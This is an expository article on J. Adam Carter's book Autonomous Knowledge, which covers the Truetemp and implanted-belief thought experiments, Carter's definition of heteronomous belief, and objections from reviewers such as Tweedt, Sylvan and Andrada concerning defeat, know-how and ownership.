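# J. Adam Carter's Autonomous Knowledge: when a true, justified belief is not one's own

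## Implanted beliefs and theories of autonomy before the book, 1990 to 2020

*Autonomous Knowledge* (2022) is a book by J. Adam Carter in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Carter's main claim is that knowledge requires autonomy. A person can have a true belief with excellent support and still lack knowledge because the belief bypassed their own thinking. Carter has in mind brain-computer interfaces and devices that implant beliefs directly, and he extends the claim from knowledge of facts to knowing how to do things. He is Professor of Philosophy at the University of Glasgow, whose *Professor J Adam Carter* page lists virtue epistemology and know-how among his main interests. Both run through the book.

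Carter's argument takes its central example from a book published in 1990 and its definition of autonomy from a debate about free will and brainwashing. Epistemologists also had a separate literature on thinking for oneself, which is mostly about a different subject despite sounding similar.

### Knowledge, luck and ability

On the traditional analysis, a person knows something when they believe it, it is true, and they are justified in believing it. Someone who reads on the departure board that the train leaves at 9:15 knows when it leaves, provided the board is right, but someone who merely guesses 9:15 does not know, even if the guess is correct.

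In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions are not enough for knowledge. A stopped clock illustrates this as well as Gettier's own examples do. You glance at the kitchen clock, which has always kept good time, and it reads ten past four. That is the correct time, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, so most philosophers deny that you know the time. Philosophers call these Gettier cases, and the standard analysis now has a fourth clause to exclude them, which requires that the belief's truth not be a matter of luck in this way. Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to word that clause.

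Virtue epistemologists hold that knowledge is true belief that comes from the believer's own competence. The "virtues" are abilities, which can be as simple as good eyesight or a sound memory. When you recognise a friend across a well-lit street, you are right because you are good at recognising faces. When you read the correct time from the stopped clock, you also use an ability, but you are right by coincidence. Ernest Sosa, who gave the theory its vocabulary, defines a competence as a disposition, based in the person, that makes success likely in normal conditions. A good driver who skids on black ice, or who drives badly after someone has drugged her, has not shown that she can't drive, because the conditions weren't normal.

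Two other virtue epistemologists, John Greco and Duncan Pritchard, disagree about how much credit the believer must deserve for a true belief to be knowledge. Greco requires the believer's ability to be the main explanation of why the belief is true. Pritchard thinks this is too strong, because a visitor who asks a passer-by the way to the station can come to know it even though the passer-by deserves most of the credit. He requires only that the believer's ability contribute significantly. Both agree that a true belief that owes nothing to the believer's abilities is not knowledge.

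### Mr. Truetemp

The example at the centre of Carter's book first appeared in Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). Lehrer imagined someone who, like a good thermometer, registers the temperature reliably. Philosophers have most often used the example against reliabilism, the family of theories on which a belief has good standing if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can say nothing in its defence. In the 1970s and 1980s several philosophers offered theories of this general kind that depend on what would have been the case had the facts been different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first was Fred Dretske's of 1971, on which a person knows when they believe for reasons that would not obtain unless the belief were true.

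A surgeon implants a small device called the tempucomp in the head of a man named Truetemp, who has no idea that he carries it. The device combines a very accurate thermometer with a computer that can generate thoughts. Its tip, about the size of a pinhead, rests unnoticed on his scalp and senses the temperature. The device then sends a message to his brain that makes him think of the temperature just recorded. These thoughts are correct. Truetemp is a little puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so obsessively, but he never checks a thermometer. The tempucomp also makes him accept each thought without reflection. One day he correctly thinks, and accepts, that it is 104 degrees. Does he know that it is 104 degrees?

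His belief, unlike the one about the clock, is not true by coincidence. Had the temperature been 95, he would have thought it was 95. Still, most people are reluctant to call his belief knowledge. Carter (2020), in *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, an open draft of the argument behind the book's second chapter, says the predominant view among epistemologists is that he lacks knowledge, but that they agree very little about why.

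Lehrer's own answer is that Truetemp is not justified in thinking it is 104 degrees, because he lacks a justified belief that the process behind the thought is reliable. *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 2, Truth and Acceptance* (Mattey, 2002) explains that Lehrer's wider theory starts from a conception of knowledge as the recognition of correct information. His answer fits this theory, since Truetemp has the correct information but no way of recognising that it is correct.

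William Alston's theory, which he set out in 1988, yields a less demanding diagnosis. Truetemp does not need an opinion about the reliability of his own mind. He needs a reason, some further belief that would count in favour of its being 104 degrees, such as the belief that the tar on the road has gone soft. Alston's version has an advantage with ordinary knowers. A small child who sees a dog in the garden surely knows that it is there, and small children have no views about the reliability of eyesight. (Whether the child has an Alston-style reason, as opposed to just an experience of a dog, is another question.)

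Greco and Pritchard grant that the tempucomp is reliable, but they deny that its reliability is an ability of Truetemp's, because the process is not integrated with the rest of his thinking. Greco's test is whether a way of forming beliefs is sensitive to the person's other ways of forming them. Pritchard (2018), in *Extended virtue epistemology*, describes what such integration normally involves. What you see prompts a memory, and the memory changes where you look next. When your eyes and your memory conflict, you discount one of them or suspend the task until you have more evidence. If the device controls Truetemp's acceptance completely, as Lehrer's description suggests, he would accept the thought "104 degrees" even while looking out at fresh snow, without the hesitation of someone with an ordinary feel for the weather.

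The last of these explanations fits the original story best, because it attributes the fault to how Truetemp's mind works and does not require him to have beliefs that many ordinary knowers lack.

But each of the three explanations names something missing that a cleverer surgeon might be able to supply. Carter exploits this in his modified versions of the case.

A few philosophers reject the verdict. James Beebe, in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* (2004), argued that Lehrer's story leaves out too much, and that readers fill the gaps with mistaken assumptions about Truetemp's situation. Beebe's paper is mainly about justification, but Carter counts it as a dissent about knowledge too. The complaint has some force, because a man who has had accurate temperature thoughts for years would have had many chances to notice that they fit the weather, and it is hard to keep imagining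 him as merely puzzled. Jennifer Nagel argues instead that reliabilists can agree that Truetemp doesn't know, because the thermometer is reliable but unreflectively accepting whatever pops into one's head is not.

### Mele's twins

Carter's theory of what goes wrong in such cases comes from work on moral responsibility. Harry Frankfurt had proposed that a person acts freely when they want to do something and also want that desire to move them. Frankfurt's willing addict cannot resist the drug but endorses the craving, and so may deserve blame for taking it. Cyr calls this a "structuralist" account because only the structure of the person's mind at the time of action counts. Applied to autonomy, the same idea becomes internalism, the view that a person's present mental state alone determines whether an attitude is autonomous.

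The obvious worry is that a brainwasher could install the whole structure, including the endorsement. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, notes that both sides of the free-will debate mostly share the intuition that such a victim is unfree, but they disagree about why. Incompatibilists, who think free will cannot exist in a deterministic world, point to the victim's lack of ultimate control, while many compatibilists point to the damage manipulation does to the victim's capacities.

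Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known version of the worry. Ann and Beth have the same values, but Ann developed hers through her own efforts over her life, while brainwashers implanted Beth's to make her match Ann. If internalism is right, they are equally autonomous with respect to those values, since their present minds do not differ in the relevant way. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, and concludes that autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have her values.

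Mele explains the difference in terms of compulsion, which requires both that a person acquired an attitude in a way that bypassed their own mental faculties and that they cannot shed it, meaning give it up or at least weaken it. If a hypnotist leaves you with a taste for opera that you can drop next week, the hypnotist has bypassed your faculties but has not compelled you to keep the taste. A mother who cannot stop caring about her children is not compelled either if her care grew out of her life with them, because it did not bypass her faculties. Mele makes an exception for people who knowingly arrange their own compulsion, but Carter later argues that knowledge allows no such exception.

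Some philosophers deny that history matters this much. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) discusses another of Mele's cases, in which manipulators turn a woman, also named Beth, into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, we may reasonably blame her, because blame is a response to ill will and hers is real, wherever it came from. This is a serious reply about blame, but it has no obvious counterpart for knowledge, because on many theories, including reliabilism, whether a belief amounts to knowledge depends on how the believer came by it.

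### Autonomous people and autonomous beliefs

Before 2020, epistemologists who wrote about autonomy usually meant intellectual self-reliance, rather than what makes a belief one's own. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to the collection in which Carter's chapter appeared begins with an ideal that Elizabeth Fricker described in 2006, a thinker who "takes no one else's word for anything" and relies only on her own faculties. Fricker thought that any human being who tried to live that way would be paranoid or badly lacking in understanding or rationality. John Hardwig had similarly argued in 1985 that a person who insisted on checking everything alone would end up with crude and uninformed beliefs.

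One response is to build good judgement into the ideal. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood hold that an autonomous thinker makes reasonable and active use of guidance from others. Relational theorists depart further from Fricker's picture. Philosophers of action had already moved away from individualist accounts of autonomy, but such accounts remained the default for belief. On a relational account of intellectual autonomy, an autonomous thinker must see herself as an equal member of a community of inquirers. Someone who has learned to regard her opinions as worthless does not meet this condition, however well she reasons.

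These are theories about people, whereas Carter asks about single beliefs. He first uses the figure of Prometheus to separate outward autonomy from inward autonomy. If Prometheus is tied to a ship, he cannot act, but he keeps an inner autonomy that he would lose if his captors also drugged and hypnotised him. Carter then distinguishes the inner autonomy of a whole person from that of a single attitude. He is interested in the autonomy of single attitudes and stays neutral about how it relates to the autonomy of the whole person. In ordinary talk, either can plainly exist without the other. A very independent thinker might have one implanted belief about the temperature, and a thoroughly servile one can still see for himself that it is raining.

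### Tools as parts of a mind

Truetemp might have remained a textbook curiosity if philosophers had not begun to take extended cognition seriously. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019) describes this as the thesis that mental states and processes sometimes extend beyond the head into objects around us. Pritchard's example is a phone. If its owner retrieves information from it as smoothly as from biological memory, the phone is part of the process of remembering.

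This was awkward for virtue epistemologists. They typically place the abilities behind knowledge inside the head, as Wheeler observes in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, a chapter for a volume that Carter co-edited. Pritchard proposes that they drop that restriction but still require integration. If the phone works together with the rest of its owner's thinking in the right way, its contribution belongs to the owner's abilities, and what the owner learns through it can be knowledge, even without independent grounds for trusting it.

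After that concession, nobody can dismiss Truetemp's belief merely because a machine produced it. His lack of reflection can't be the whole problem either, since smooth, unreflective use is what makes the phone a candidate for part of its owner's mind. On Pritchard's view, whether Truetemp has knowledge then depends entirely on integration, which surgeons might one day be able to implant along with the thermometer.

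## Carter's argument and definition of an autonomous belief, 2020 to 2022

In the first chapter of *Autonomous Knowledge*, Carter gives Truetemp a series of better implants, each supplying something other philosophers thought he lacked, and asks each time whether Truetemp now knows the temperature.

### Better implants

The first upgrade is a reply to Lehrer and Alston, who both thought Truetemp needed a further belief to support his belief about the temperature. Carter calls the case TRUETEMP*, and Sylvan quotes it in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*. The device compels Truetemp to believe that it is 104 degrees. It also compels him to believe something that supports this, for example that the tar on the road has gone soft, and to base the first belief on the second. In the draft, where the device is called the "Tempucomp Deluxe", Carter adds that the extra belief could just as well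 be the one Lehrer asked for, that the process is reliable.

Carter thinks that Truetemp still doesn't know. If a belief that a gadget forced on him is not knowledge, a supporting belief that the same gadget forced on him in the same way is no better, so basing the first belief on the second does not improve it.

Chris Tweedt's 2022 review of *Autonomous Knowledge* mentions another version in which the device compels all of Truetemp's beliefs. This would presumably satisfy philosophers who think a belief is supported by fitting with the believer's other beliefs, since the device could make them all fit together.

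Carter uses a different case to answer Greco and Pritchard, because they attributed Truetemp's lack of knowledge to a lack of integration, not a missing belief. In TRUETEMP***, the implant rapidly rewires Truetemp's brain so that the temperature process works together with the rest of his thinking. Unlike the original Truetemp, he would hesitate to accept "104 degrees" if he saw snow outside, but only because the device also controls how he weighs what he sees. In the draft, Carter grants that Truetemp may now have a real ability, though the device compels him to exercise it, but still denies that he knows the temperature.

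This verdict is less secure than the one about TRUETEMP*. Greco and Pritchard never said that compulsion was the problem, so they have no reason to think that the new Truetemp shares the old one's fault. Carter has to rely on an intuition that not every reader shares. Tweedt points out that someone with an artificial heart can have a healthy circulatory system, and asks why someone with an artificial cognitive device couldn't have a healthy mind and know things. Felipe Morales Carbonell, in another review of *Autonomous Knowledge*, objects that Carter takes the majority verdict on Truetemp for granted from the start. Most epistemologists deny that Truetemp has knowledge, but that is not necessarily evidence that he lacks it. Morales Carbonell wants Carter to show that people stop attributing knowledge when they learn that a belief is not autonomous.

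### From the cases to a new condition

Carter concludes from the series that no truth-related condition on knowledge, such as justification or reliability, can explain why Truetemp doesn't know. For any such condition, we can imagine a device that produces beliefs that meet it while bypassing the person's own thinking.

One possible reply is that some condition of this kind will prove impossible for any device to meet, however advanced. Carter says that most of the literature has in effect taken this route. Another is to accept that Truetemp knows, as Beebe in effect does. Carter rejects both replies. He concludes that Truetemp lacks knowledge because his belief isn't autonomous, and that knowledge therefore requires autonomy as well as truth, justification and the absence of luck. He also considers whether Truetemp ought to have some doubt that would undermine his belief, but he sees no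 straightforward way to say what Truetemp ought to believe that would count against the temperature being 104 degrees.

In the draft, Carter asks the reader only to assume that his option is worth exploring. In the book he makes a stronger claim, that the autonomy condition neither entails nor follows from "any epistemic condition on knowledge". A handful of cases is limited support for such a general claim. A device can supply a reason or a reliable process, but some conditions might require by definition that the believer's own competence produce the belief, and no device could meet those for the believer. Sylvan argues that Sosa's theory already contains such a condition, which would make a separate autonomy condition redundant.

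### Agreeing to the implant

Truetemp did not know that he carried a device, and one might suspect that this is why his belief seems alien. People who buy brain implants will presumably know what they are buying.

Carter answers with two versions of a car crash. In the first, someone forces you to take hallucinogenic drugs and puts you behind the wheel of a moving car, and you crash. In the second, you chose to take the drugs. You have equally little control over your mind during both crashes, but most writers on moral responsibility would blame you only for the second, because you caused your own incapacity. But if Truetemp had willingly paid a scientist to experiment on him, Carter thinks this would make no obvious difference to whether he knows the temperature. His choice may make him responsible for his condition, but it doesn't improve his grasp of how hot it is.

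Tweedt compares a consenting Truetemp to a student who chooses a class with a professor she considers reliable, then passively absorbs what the professor says. The student surely learns something. But her advantage over Truetemp is that she considers the professor reliable, and she would still have this advantage if her parents had enrolled her against her will. Carter allows for this in a footnote, saying it might well matter if Truetemp had also learned how the device works.

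Carter concludes that knowledge requires a different kind of autonomy than moral responsibility does. A philosopher can therefore accept his account of knowledge and still agree with Frankfurt about blame.

### Twins and pianists

Carter adapts Mele's twins to argue against internalism about autonomy. Ann and Beth are mentally identical, and both believe that Cicero's scribe was named Tiro. Ann read it in a book. Scientists wanted Beth to be just like Ann, so they brainwashed her until her psychology matched Ann's on all matters of Roman history. Carter takes it as clear that Ann's belief is autonomous and Beth's is not. If so, internalism is false, since on that view two people with the same present psychology cannot differ in this way.

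Philosophers usually use such twins to argue that the two are alike. Many people think that if an evil demon deceives someone whose mind is otherwise exactly like yours, that person's beliefs are as justified as yours, and internalists about justification take this as support for their view. Carter does not need to deny this, because he allows that Beth may be just as justified as Ann and says only that she is less autonomous.

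Carter also applies to beliefs the older worry about Frankfurt's theory, that a brainwasher could install the endorsement too.

John Christman's theory avoids this by making an attitude's autonomy depend on how a person would feel if she learned where it came from. In Christman's example, a woman discovers that someone abused her as a child and comes to reject many of the traits she owes to him. She does not remember that he also taught her the piano, which she still loves. If she knew, she would feel alienated from her playing too, so on Christman's view it is already non-autonomous. A person may have no idea how she would react, so autonomy on this theory does not depend on her present mental state alone.

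The test works on a Truetemp who learns in therapy about his operation and disowns the beliefs that he can trace to it, but doesn't realise that "104 degrees" is one of them. He would disown that belief too if he knew. Carter nevertheless rejects the test as an account of knowledge, because feelings about a belief's origin can be wildly out of step with its quality:

- Truetemp learns yesterday's temperature from an expert meteorologist. A meteorologist treated him badly when he was a child, so he feels alienated from the belief when he finds out where he got it. It is still a perfectly good piece of knowledge.
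- Another Truetemp is a transhumanist, someone who welcomes the merging of people and machines. When he finds out about the tempucomp he is delighted. It is hard to believe that he knows the temperature because of his philosophical opinions, while a Truetemp who disliked such technology would not.

Another problem with Christman's test is that it requires a person to be able to realistically imagine an alternative to the attitude in question. Nobody can do this for a simple mathematical truth or for the belief that bachelors are unmarried, so such beliefs would fail the test no matter how people acquired them.

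### Building the definition

Carter takes the two parts of his account from Mele's theory of compulsion. In the first version, a belief is heteronomous when the person acquired it in a way that bypassed their cognitive faculties and, as a result, cannot shed it.

Carter includes the second part because of a case called TRUETEMP-SHEDDABLE. The device gives Truetemp his temperature beliefs as before, but he can now easily drop one by judging it false in light of his other beliefs. He examines the belief that it is 104 degrees, learns in doing so that the mechanism behind it is reliable, and decides to keep it. Carter stipulates that the device does not compel this scrutiny. He finds it "not at all evident" that this Truetemp lacks knowledge, even though the belief originally bypassed his faculties. If bypassing were enough to make a belief heteronomous, Truetemp could never come to know the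 temperature from it, however carefully he checked.

Carter then makes three changes to the first version.

If surgeons installed a tempucomp in a newborn with no cognitive faculties, the device would have nothing to bypass. The definition would then count the resulting beliefs as autonomous, even if the child could never shed them. Carter therefore adds that a process may *preempt* a person's faculties by forming the belief before those faculties exist.

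The next change concerns people who use their faculties badly. In *Partially Autonomous Belief*, Schwengerer quotes two of the book's cases about a man named Julian. An enhancement team wants to make Julian "NASA material", but he is too lazy to study, so they plan to implant basic facts about aeronautics in his mind. They let him consider each fact first, look it up if he likes, and veto any he doesn't accept, but he is extremely drunk and approves them all. In the other case he is sober, but the team is short of time and won't let him consult books or a computer. He approves whatever sounds plausible given the little he knows.

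Julian uses his faculties in both cases, so the implant does not bypass them altogether. Carter thinks this does not make the beliefs any more autonomous, so he replaces "faculties" with Sosa's "competences". Sosa calls the underlying skill the seat of a competence, and a person can exercise the competence only in the right shape and situation. The implant bypasses Julian's competences in both cases, because he is in bad shape when he is drunk and in a bad situation when he has no books.

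The sober Julian is the harder of the two to classify. In the corresponding case in the draft, Truetemp has no information and decides by flipping a coin, which plainly involves no competence. Julian, however, is trying to judge, and he might know enough to judge a few of the items well. Schwengerer later argued that a process can bypass someone's competences only in part.

Carter's last, small change is to ask whether Truetemp could shed his belief *easily enough*, which restricts the question to possibilities close to the actual situation. A person could shed almost any belief in some far-fetched circumstance. Lightning might strike Truetemp in just the right way to rewire his brain, for example, and Carter does not want this remote possibility to make Truetemp's belief autonomous.

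### The final version

With these changes, a belief is heteronomous if and only if:

1. the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or preempted their cognitive competences, and
2. as a result, they cannot easily enough shed it.

A belief is heteronomous when both clauses hold and autonomous otherwise. A belief with a bad origin can therefore be autonomous if its holder can easily drop it, and a belief that is impossible to drop can be autonomous if its origin was good.

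| Belief | Did its origin bypass or preempt competences? | Can the person easily shed it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brainwashed belief that no evidence can move | Yes | No | Heteronomous |
| An implanted temperature belief that its holder is free to reject | Yes | Yes | Autonomous |
| A belief you get from a friend you have good reason to trust | No | Yes | Autonomous |
| Your belief that 2 + 2 = 4 | No | No | Autonomous |

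On Carter's reading, the original Truetemp can't give up his belief, so he belongs in the first row. The last row shows how the definition avoids the problem that mathematics caused for Christman. You can't give up the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, but no one bypassed your thinking to give it to you. An autonomous belief may still fall short of knowledge, since your friend could be wrong.

### Problems with the shedding clause

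Tweedt argues that the second clause makes some beliefs autonomous that Carter wants to exclude. Suppose the device rewires all of Truetemp's thinking without his permission and also makes him drop a temperature belief whenever he gets strong evidence against it. He can then easily shed the belief, so it is autonomous by the definition. But Carter says that Truetemp's belief is not autonomous when a device has remapped his mind in this way. Tweedt recommends that Carter remove the shedding clause and keep only the one about how the person acquired the belief.

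Carter's description of TRUETEMP-SHEDDABLE suggests an answer. In that case, nothing compels the scrutiny, and the power to revise the belief belongs entirely to Truetemp. In Tweedt's case, the device also controls the revision. If we read the second clause as being about whether Truetemp himself can shed the belief, not whether the device would remove it for him, his belief is still heteronomous.

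This seems to be the right way to read the clause, but it requires Carter to say what makes scrutiny uncompelled. He can't say that the scrutiny must be autonomous, because autonomy is what he is trying to define. He could require that it use competences the person did not get from the device, but someone whose whole mind the device has rewired might not have any left. Such a person could then never make the beliefs his own, no matter how long he lived with them or how well he checked them.

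TRUETEMP-SHEDDABLE is weaker evidence for the clause than it seems, because it changes two things at once. Truetemp gains the ability to drop his belief, and he also examines it and discovers that the mechanism is reliable. If he could easily drop the belief but never thought about it, it would still be autonomous by Carter's definition. If the device also gave him a good reason for the belief, as in TRUETEMP*, and he could drop that reason just as easily, he would seem no closer to knowing the temperature than he was in TRUETEMP*. Yet Carter could no longer attribute this to a lack of autonomy. So the checking, rather than the ability to drop the belief, probably made the difference in TRUETEMP-SHEDDABLE.

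Pritchard and Sylvan both suggest ways to improve Carter's first clause. In a reply to the book, Pritchard objects that the clause covers only how a person acquired a belief, although a belief with a bad origin can become autonomous if the person later integrates it with the rest of their thinking. Sylvan suggests that the believer's competence must show in either forming or maintaining the belief. The Truetemp who checks his belief would pass this test, unlike the one who never thinks about it.

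### Can Beth change her mind?

Carter says in the draft that his definition easily explains the difference between the twins, because Beth's belief has a history of compulsion and Ann's does not. Under the definition, Beth's belief has such a history only if she cannot easily shed it. Carter never argues that she can't, and it is hard to see why she couldn't. If a classicist showed Ann good evidence that Cicero's scribe had a different name, she would presumably change her mind. Beth has the same psychology, so she would do so just as readily. Her belief then counts as autonomous, the opposite of what Carter wants. Neither Tweedt nor Sylvan raises this difficulty, but it follows from how Carter sets up the case.

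If Carter supposed that the brainwashing made Beth immune to evidence, she would no longer be Ann's twin, and an internalist could explain the difference between them by their present minds. He could instead suppose that the scientists are ready to brainwash her again if she wavers. That would make her belief hard to shed without any change to her mind, but the scientists' present plans, rather than how she got the belief, would make it heteronomous. Requiring that her scrutiny be uncompelled does not help much either, because the scientists changed only her psychology about Roman history and left her general ability to weigh evidence her own.

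A different example would support Carter's argument better. Mele's twins shared deep values, which people can rarely give up at will, whereas people easily correct a belief about the name of Cicero's scribe. Suppose that Ann and Beth share a conviction that neither can give up. Ann formed hers through years of competent thinking, and scientists implanted Beth's. The definition now separates them as Carter intended, even though their present minds do not differ, so he can still use twins like these against internalism.

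Sylvan defends the original Beth on other grounds. If she really is Ann's duplicate, her belief is an exercise of her rational capacities as much as Ann's is, and she may know that the scribe was Tiro despite the strange way she came to believe it. Sylvan compares her to a North Korean citizen who trusts state television out of patriotism and learns the local weather from it. The comparison is imperfect because the citizen really did watch the forecast, whereas Beth, if she is exactly like Ann, presumably seems to remember reading about Tiro in a book she never opened. This false memory may be part of why people hesitate to say that she knows.

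## The book on lost knowledge, skill and the value of autonomy, with the objections to each

If knowledge requires autonomy, a person might lose knowledge by finding out that a belief is not autonomous. Carter defends this consequence in the third chapter of *Autonomous Knowledge*. He asks in the fourth whether skills must be autonomous too, and explains in the fifth why autonomy would make knowledge more valuable.

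### Learning that someone implanted a belief

You can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a belief as defeasible if it can lose some or all of its good standing. A defeater is the information that causes the loss.

Suppose you locked the back door this morning and remember doing it. At noon a neighbour rings to say the door is open. He is looking at the wrong house, but you can't tell. His call is a *rebutting* defeater, because it gives you a reason to think your belief that you locked the door is false. Suppose instead that your doctor rings to warn you that your new sleeping pills give people vivid false memories of household chores. She has mixed up your prescription with someone else's, but again you can't tell. Her call is an *undercutting* defeater, because it gives you a reason to distrust your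 memory of locking the door but no reason to think the door is open. Most epistemologists would say that after either call you no longer know you locked the door, even though you did.

Carter adds the *heteronomous* defeater, which is evidence that a belief is not autonomous. In an example that Tweedt describes, the FBI's Director of Behavioral Sciences tells a man that one of his beliefs comes from a memory implanted as part of an experiment lasting several years. The Director does not say that the belief is false, and he doesn't have to say that the memory is unreliable, since the experimenters might have implanted only things they had carefully checked. A doctor's warning about your memory matters because it makes the memory less likely to be right, but on Carter's view the Director's news can take away the man's knowledge even if his memory is very likely to be right.

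It is hard to tell whether the example supports this. Most people told this by the FBI would suspect that the memory was false, and that suspicion is an ordinary undercutting defeater. The Director could remove it by adding that everything the team implanted is true. But then the man has a well-placed official's word for the belief, which is a good reason to keep it, and he may now know it on that basis. Any assurance that the implant is reliable will also be some evidence for what was implanted, so we can't easily imagine a case in which someone lacks knowledge only because the belief was implanted.

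Carter considers the worry that his intuitions about such cases depend on his theory. Someone who already thinks that knowledge requires autonomy will feel that the Director's news destroys the knowledge, while someone who doesn't may only suspect an error. Morales Carbonell thinks that the same worry affects many of the book's cases. The worry matters less here, because Carter presents the new kind of defeat as a consequence of the autonomy condition. If the arguments about Truetemp succeed, he doesn't need the FBI example as further evidence.

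It is also unclear what the man loses. If the Director is telling the truth and the man cannot shed the belief, it was heteronomous from the start, so he never had knowledge to lose. Ordinary defeaters work similarly. If the back door had been open all along, you never knew that it was locked, and the neighbour's call would only have taken away your justification. But Carter argues that a heteronomous belief can be justified, so it isn't obvious why learning that a belief is heteronomous should make it less justified. He could say that people should not keep beliefs that they don't take to be knowledge, though many philosophers would dispute that principle. And if the man drops the belief as soon as he hears the news, he could apparently shed it easily, so it was autonomous by Carter's definition.

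### The chess chip

Intellectualists think that knowing how to do something consists in knowing a fact. For them, a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and thinks of that way in a suitably practical manner. If they are right, know-how requires autonomy because knowledge of facts does. Anti-intellectualists, as Carter and Czarnecki explain in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, think that people know how to do things because of their abilities, not their beliefs. Carter's fourth chapter is mainly about how an anti-intellectualist could make room for autonomy.

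Carter imagines a man who plays a certain chess move because an implanted chip makes him do it, and who has no idea why the move is played. We can suppose that the chip reliably picks strong moves, so the man beats everyone at his club. Carter denies that the man knows how to play like this. He concludes that know-how cannot just be "some suitably specified success-oriented disposition", since a person can have such a disposition because of a mechanism that is not his own.

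Intellectualists had already used similar cases against their opponents. John Bengson and Marc Moffett imagined Irina, a novice skater who is badly wrong about how to do a jump called the Salchow. Whenever she tries to do it her way, a neurological abnormality makes her body perform the correct sequence instead. She can do the jump reliably, but she does not seem to know how to do it. Bengson and Moffett conclude that know-how requires a correct understanding of the activity. Carter wants to agree that reliable ability is not enough for know-how, but without accepting intellectualism.

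Carter's solution is that a person who exercises know-how must be responsible for what she does, in the sense of having *guidance control* over it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea for moral responsibility. In a standard example of Fischer's, a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. The instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go any other way, so she could not have made it go elsewhere. She still guided the car, because it turned in response to her own steering.

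As Tweedt sets out Carter's version, guidance control has two parts:

1. The mechanism that produces the action is *reasons-responsive*, which means that the person would act differently if she had good reasons to.
2. The person *owns* the mechanism. She reasonably takes herself to be the source of what it brings about, and she reasonably takes herself to be a fair target for praise, blame and similar reactions to the results.

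The man with the chip plausibly fails both parts. Suppose he is playing his young daughter and wants to let her win. If his hand still makes the strongest move, the mechanism is not responding to his reasons. If his clubmates congratulate him on a brilliant sacrifice, he should feel like a fraud, because he had no idea why he was giving up his queen.

### Devices that people grow up with

Carter thinks a skill can be someone's own even if it depends on technology. A person can rely on a faculty she has had since birth, whether natural or implanted, because she has had time to calibrate it. People learn early, for example, that a straight stick looks bent in water, and they stop being fooled. Someone who has had a chip since birth could likewise have learned when it misfires and when to ignore it, so Carter allows that she has know-how. Someone who got the same chip last week does not yet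 have that know-how, but she can acquire it by learning how the device behaves.

This need not conflict with the second chapter, where Carter extended his definition of a heteronomous belief to cover a newborn with a tempucomp. He was worried there about a child who could never shed the beliefs the device produced. Someone who has learned to spot her device's mistakes can reject the beliefs it produces, so her beliefs would pass the test.

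The first of Tweedt's two objections to this account of skill is that a device could also produce the sense of ownership. It could rewire a man's mind so that he takes himself to be the source of his moves, and give him reasons to think he deserves credit for them. Carter rejected internalism about autonomy because a manipulator can bring about any state of mind, and his conditions for ownership seem open to the same objection. Tweedt suggests that Carter drop the references to what the person believes. A person would then own a mechanism only if she really is the source of its results and a fair target for reactions to them.

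Carter might answer that the word "reasonably" already rules such cases out. If a device forces someone to have a flattering opinion of his own chess, perhaps that opinion is not reasonable. But TRUETEMP* was meant to show that a device can supply good reasons along with a belief. If an implanted opinion can't be reasonable even when the device has supplied reasons for it, then reasonableness depends on where the opinion came from, and ownership is an external condition after all. Tweedt's version is more direct, but Carter must still explain what makes the man, and not the chip, the source of a move. The natural explanation would appeal to the history of the skill, as in his account of belief.

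The second objection is that calibration seems to improve a skill rather than make it one's own. A player who learns that her chip is bad at endgames and starts ignoring it there has become a better player. Tweedt thinks Carter must either say that ownership has nothing to do with reliability, and give up what he says about long-used devices, or accept that people own a mechanism to the extent that they have developed their skill with it. If he accepts the second option, autonomy would not be independent of skill.

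The objection is less convincing if the chip never misfires. Its owner cannot win more games by calibrating it, because it already finds the best move every time. She can still study its choices until she understands why they work and could tell if something had gone wrong. On Carter's account she would gain know-how without winning any more games, so ownership can increase while reliability stays the same. But noticing errors and understanding moves are also skills, so although Carter can separate autonomy from skill at winning, he probably cannot separate it from skill altogether.

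Tweedt also thinks Carter's treatment of long-used devices undermines the book's first chapter. If calibrating and integrating a device can eventually give someone know-how, it is unclear why the same process could not give the rewired Truetemp knowledge of the temperature. Carter denied that Truetemp knows the temperature in TRUETEMP***, but the rewiring in that case is immediate. He could consistently say that Truetemp might come to know the temperature after years of testing the device for himself, provided the device did not control the tests.

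### Children and other unsophisticated agents

A two-year-old knows how to stack blocks. She probably does not see herself as a fair target for praise, and she has no view about the reliability of her motor system. If all know-how requires ownership, it seems that she doesn't know how to stack them.

Andrada (2024), in *Does know-how need to be autonomous?*, argues that Carter avoids this result by treating enhanced and unenhanced agents unequally. Carter allows young children some know-how without autonomy but requires autonomy from people with implants. Andrada thinks Carter should require it from everyone, along the lines he describes, and that young children can meet the requirement.

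The unequal treatment is a problem for Carter. If the child can know how to stack blocks without owning the mechanism behind her skill, the man with the chip can't lack know-how just because he doesn't own the mechanism behind his. Carter needs another reason to hold the man to a higher standard. He might say that the child developed her skill through her own efforts, while the man got his through surgery. But then the origin of a skill would matter more than how the person who has it sees herself, which would be another reason to adopt something like Tweedt's external condition.

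Andrada's proposal avoids the inequality, but it needs a sense of ownership that a small child could have. Andrada asks how ownership relates to self-regulation, the capacity to monitor and correct one's own performance, which Gilbert Ryle associated with intelligent action. A child whose tower keeps falling will try a wider block at the bottom. If such correction were enough for ownership, the child would qualify and the man with the chip would not, since he has no idea which of his moves need correcting. Self-correction would also be a weaker requirement than seeing oneself as answerable.

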